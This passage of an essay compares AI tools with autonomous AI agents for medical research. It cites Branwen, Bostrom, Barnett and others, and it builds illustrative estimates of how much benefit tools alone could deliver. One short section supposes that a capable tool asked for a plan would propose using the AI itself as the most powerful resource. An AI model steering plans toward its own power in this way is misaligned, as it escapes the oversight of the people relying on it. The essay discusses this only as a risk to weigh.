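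In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that researchers with powerful tools could get almost everything people want from AI. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting, because medical advances would be of little use if AI led to war or social collapse.

Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, developed a scenario in which powerful systems with limited agency provide many of the benefits that people expect from AGI. Its writers, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, interviewed experts for the scenario. According to Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, it runs to 2035 and is a starting point for criticism, not a prediction.

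Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred this future, at least for the near term. They were not a neutral sample, since they included Aguirre. One of the organisers later explained that most saw tool AI as a temporary solution that would keep AGI possible in the future. The interviews show that informed people find the idea attractive, but they do not measure how many treatments it would produce.

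### Do agents simply work better?

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not stay with tool AIs for long. His first reason is economic. He gives the example of a program trained to recognise useful drugs while doctors run the trials, and argues that people eventually become the slowest part of any such arrangement. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, improving the program can at most double the speed of the process. People can also make the results worse. In chess, teams of a person and a program once had an advantage, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost because of the person's mistakes.

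His second reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Trials that adapt to early results, for instance, can often stop sooner than trials with a fixed plan. Branwen adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so it should never do worse than a tool.

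Branwen correctly predicted that companies would build agents, which the leading AI developers now sell. The strength of his economic argument in medicine depends on what share of the time goes to human decisions. Suppose chemists need 28 days to make and test a batch of compounds, and two days to decide what to make next. Removing the two days makes each round only 7% faster. If robots cut the laboratory work to one day, removing the same two days makes each round three times as fast. Branwen's argument is therefore fairly weak for today's laboratories but will become much stronger as they automate. It remains weak for trials, which take years no matter who chooses the drug.

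The argument about intelligence uses a much broader meaning of agency than the one at issue. Branwen counts attention mechanisms as agency, and these only let a program give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. AlphaFold has them but doesn't pursue a goal in the world. A system like Scientist AI could also choose which experiment to run, as long as people ran it. An agent that can behave like a tool isn't necessarily as safe as one, because its users have to trust it to stop acting when it should.

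*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, gives a different reason. If someone asks a capable AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan will probably use the most powerful resource available, which may be the AI itself. This is a good reason to be careful with open-ended medical requests, such as "How should we cure Alzheimer's disease?", but it does not apply to narrow questions, such as which of ten molecules is least likely to damage the liver.

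Branwen also warns that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, until they approve nearly everything. A research team that asks the software what to do next every morning and always follows the answer is using an agent, even if the team calls it a tool. Controlled trials give medicine some protection against bad advice, because a drug has to pass them however much its developers trust the program that suggested it, but trials would not reveal that people had stopped making the decisions.

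### MRI scanners and helium plants

In response to Matthew Barnett's 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a reader named Guy Raveh suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold while slowing down language models. Barnett made a broader argument in his reply on 21 March, saying that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general agents able to replace workers in many kinds of jobs.

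Barnett argues that if governments had spent more on medical research in 1925, hospitals still would not have had MRI scanners, because these also required other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. He likewise expects that better medical AI alone will not cure cancer or reverse ageing. He thinks general agents could build everything else that medicine needs, but that this broad ability also makes them dangerous, so "you can't eliminate the danger without making them less useful".

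The history of medicine supports much of this. Penicillin needed fermentation tanks and 21 companies, and the mRNA vaccines needed lipid nanoparticles that other groups had developed mainly for other drugs. But people built these industries without AI, and engineers could use AI tools too. Raveh's suggestion covers only biological tools, while Aguirre wants powerful tools in every field. In the MRI example, even a huge workforce in 1925 would first have had to discover nuclear magnetic resonance, the physical effect that the scanners use.

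Barnett is right that a system able to do almost any job could do both more good and more harm than a narrow one, but the two need not grow at the same rate. An agent that recruits patients and books hospital staff doesn't need to know how to write malware, and medicine would lose very little if the agent were limited to its job. The good is much harder to separate from the potential harm in an agent meant to run thousands of research programmes in many fields, because nobody can say in advance which skills it will need.

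### Lives lost to delay

Any slower route also means that more people die before the benefits arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

His simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, average life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

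(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Bostrom also considers waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says the models do not by themselves justify any particular policy.

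In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One reason to reject it is that Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. He chose this limit deliberately, and in 2003 he had shown that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce extinction risk and future generations also count.

Slow trials are a weak objection because they would lower the threshold only slightly. If everyone had to wait ten years after the launch for the new treatments, and people kept dying at today's rate until then, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 96%, since ten years is short compared with the 1,400 years at stake.

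A better reply is that in Bostrom's simple model, medicine doesn't improve at all without superintelligence. If safe tools could provide half of the extra 1,360 years, people would expect to live 720 years without superintelligence, and the highest risk worth taking would fall to about 49%. But if tools added only 20 years, the highest risk worth taking would still be about 96%. The argument therefore depends on whether tools could make large gains against ageing.

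Bostrom accepts that such gains would change the best timing for superintelligence. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. By a simple calculation, five years at today's risk of death plus 45 years at a tenth of it would equal the risk people now face over 9.5 years. He doubts that medicine will improve that quickly without superintelligence, partly because of clinical trials.

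Barnett estimates that delaying AI by ten years would cause nearly a billion additional deaths. That looks too high, since about 620 million people die in ten years at the current rate of 170,000 a day, and even very good medicine would not prevent all of those deaths. But Aguirre understates the harm of delay when he says that almost everyone could still benefit from AGI if society waited. At the current rate, about 1.2 billion people would die over 20 years.

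Choosing tools would result in fewer preventable deaths than stopping AI altogether. It would still allow the deaths that agents would have prevented and tools would not, and the number of those depends on how much of the benefit tools can provide.

### An estimate

The table brings together the planning ratings for past cases. The last column gives something that a bounded question would probably not have supplied.

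| Case | Main route | Discovery | Development | What people had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Chance | Low | High | The decision to restart the work |
| Cisplatin | Chance | Medium | Medium | The idea of trying it on cancer |
| Iproniazid | Chance | Low | Low | Attention to patients' moods |
| Sildenafil | Chance | Low | Medium | Willingness to take the reports seriously |
| Salvarsan | Screening | High | Medium | The choice of what to make next |
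| Statins | Screening | Medium | High | The decisions to continue |
| Artemisinin | Screening | Medium | Medium | Doubt about boiling the plant |
| Ivacaftor | Screening | Medium | Medium | Fourteen years of funding |
| Cimetidine | Design | High | Medium | Doubt about the strategy |
| Captopril | Design | High | Not rated | A new focus on the enzyme |
| Imatinib | Design | Medium | High | Pressure on the company |
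| mRNA vaccines | Relay | High | Medium | Persistence through years of rejection |
| GLP-1 drugs | Relay | High | High | The decision to try obesity |
| Polio vaccine | Relay | High | Medium | An experiment that others thought pointless |
| CRISPR | Relay | High | Not rated | Ten years of interest in odd repeats |

Ten of the 15 cases rate high in at least one stage, and only iproniazid rates low in both, so most of these breakthroughs needed long-term planning. But people did that planning, and they mostly supplied judgement, money or stubbornness, which people using AI tools could supply again.

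A rough estimate needs two numbers for each route. The first is the route's share of the medical benefit that AI could bring if researchers had both agents and tools. The second is the tools' coverage, or how much of the route's benefit people would eventually get with tools alone. All of these numbers are illustrative, since no survey has measured them.

| Route | Share of benefit | Coverage by tools | Contribution | Contribution if design and relay coverage are halved |
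|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Screening | 30% | 90% | 27% | 27% |
| Design | 30% | 80% | 24% | 12% |
| Relay | 15% | 40% | 6% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 69.5% | 54.5% |

Screening has the highest coverage because people choose the test and most of what remains is prediction. Design is a little lower because an agent could run more programmes at once and might question a failing strategy. Chance is only 50% because an agent that can investigate anything strange might catch many more accidents than automatic checks would. Relays have the lowest coverage because nobody knows whom or what to ask when the useful finding is in a distant field.

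On these numbers, AI tools that only answer questions would deliver about 70% of the benefit. That falls to about 55% if coverage for design and relays is halved, and to about 48% if coverage for chance discoveries is halved too. With the original coverages, relays would have to provide more than about 71% of the benefit to bring the total below half, assuming the other routes kept their relative sizes. With coverage halved for design and relays only, a relay share of about 26% would be enough.

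The share of the benefit that question-answering AI could deliver falls only when agents can do something that people using such AI cannot or will not do. Poor predictions would not necessarily lower it. If no AI can forecast what a drug will do in patients, agents will choose bad candidates too, and both kinds of AI will deliver less benefit.

Some of the benefit lies outside these four routes. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) discusses catching cancers earlier. About a third of patients whose breast cancer has spread survive for five years, compared with nearly all of those whose cancer has not. Part of that gap arises because doctors start counting sooner when they find a cancer early, but Demsas's notes cite a trial in which AI detection software, which only has to read scans, contributed to a 12% fall in cancers that appeared between screenings. For some other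 diseases, the main problem is getting existing treatments to patients. Drugs cure about 95% of the hepatitis C patients who take them, yet two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment.

Coverage also doesn't measure how quickly the benefit arrives. Suppose agents would deliver all of the benefit over ten years and tools would deliver 70% of it over 20 years, both at a steady rate. After ten years, tools would have delivered 35%. Someone who will need a treatment within ten years could accept the 70% estimate and still want agents. The delay from relying on tools may be only a year or two for a single drug, but much longer across all of medicine if there were too few people to run the extra programmes.

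### What history leaves out

Every number in the estimate depends on future treatments resembling past ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will. Researchers tend to find the easier treatments first, as Scannell and Bosley's explanation for rising costs implies, and the remaining problems may be of a different kind. Research cited in Demsas's notes found that current drugs can't reach about 85% of proteins, including two important cancer proteins that researchers have been trying to target for decades.

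This makes discovery harder for agents as well as for tools. Being able to work through several steps alone helps an agent little if it cannot check whether each step worked. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who debated Demsas, doubts that language models will do as well in cancer research as in tasks where they can easily check the answer.

Past methods also reflect human limits, such as slow tests and poor predictions. Better predictions would let researchers design some treatments they would otherwise have to find by screening, and would shorten the planning horizon for both methods. That strengthens the case for AI that only answers questions. But people have never been able to direct 10,000 research projects as one plan. If some treatments can be found only that way, nobody could have found them yet, so the 15 cases can't show how many there are.

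Long-term planning is most likely to matter for ageing and Alzheimer's disease, because either might need a long series of discoveries, each depending on the one before. Suppose a finding takes two years to reach the next group that can use it. Five handovers would add ten years, and 15 would add 30. One planner who followed the whole chain could avoid much of that delay, though a good literature tool might avoid some of it too.

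Agents are also more likely to fail on long chains of steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it has only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps correctly. If people check its work and catch half the errors, the chance rises to 60%. Bisht and colleagues found that agents often ignore contrary evidence, which suggests that such checks would be valuable for now, but agents may get better at correcting themselves.

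If slowing ageing provides most of the benefit, as it does in Bostrom's model, and requires a relay, then relays could easily account for more than 71% of the benefit, the share at which tools deliver less than half. This is the most serious challenge to the 70% estimate, but it holds only if ageing is treatable and the long chain of research needs an AI to plan it. An institution like the polio foundation could instead pursue the goal for longer than any one researcher, pay for the unpopular experiments and give each group tools that the polio researchers never had.
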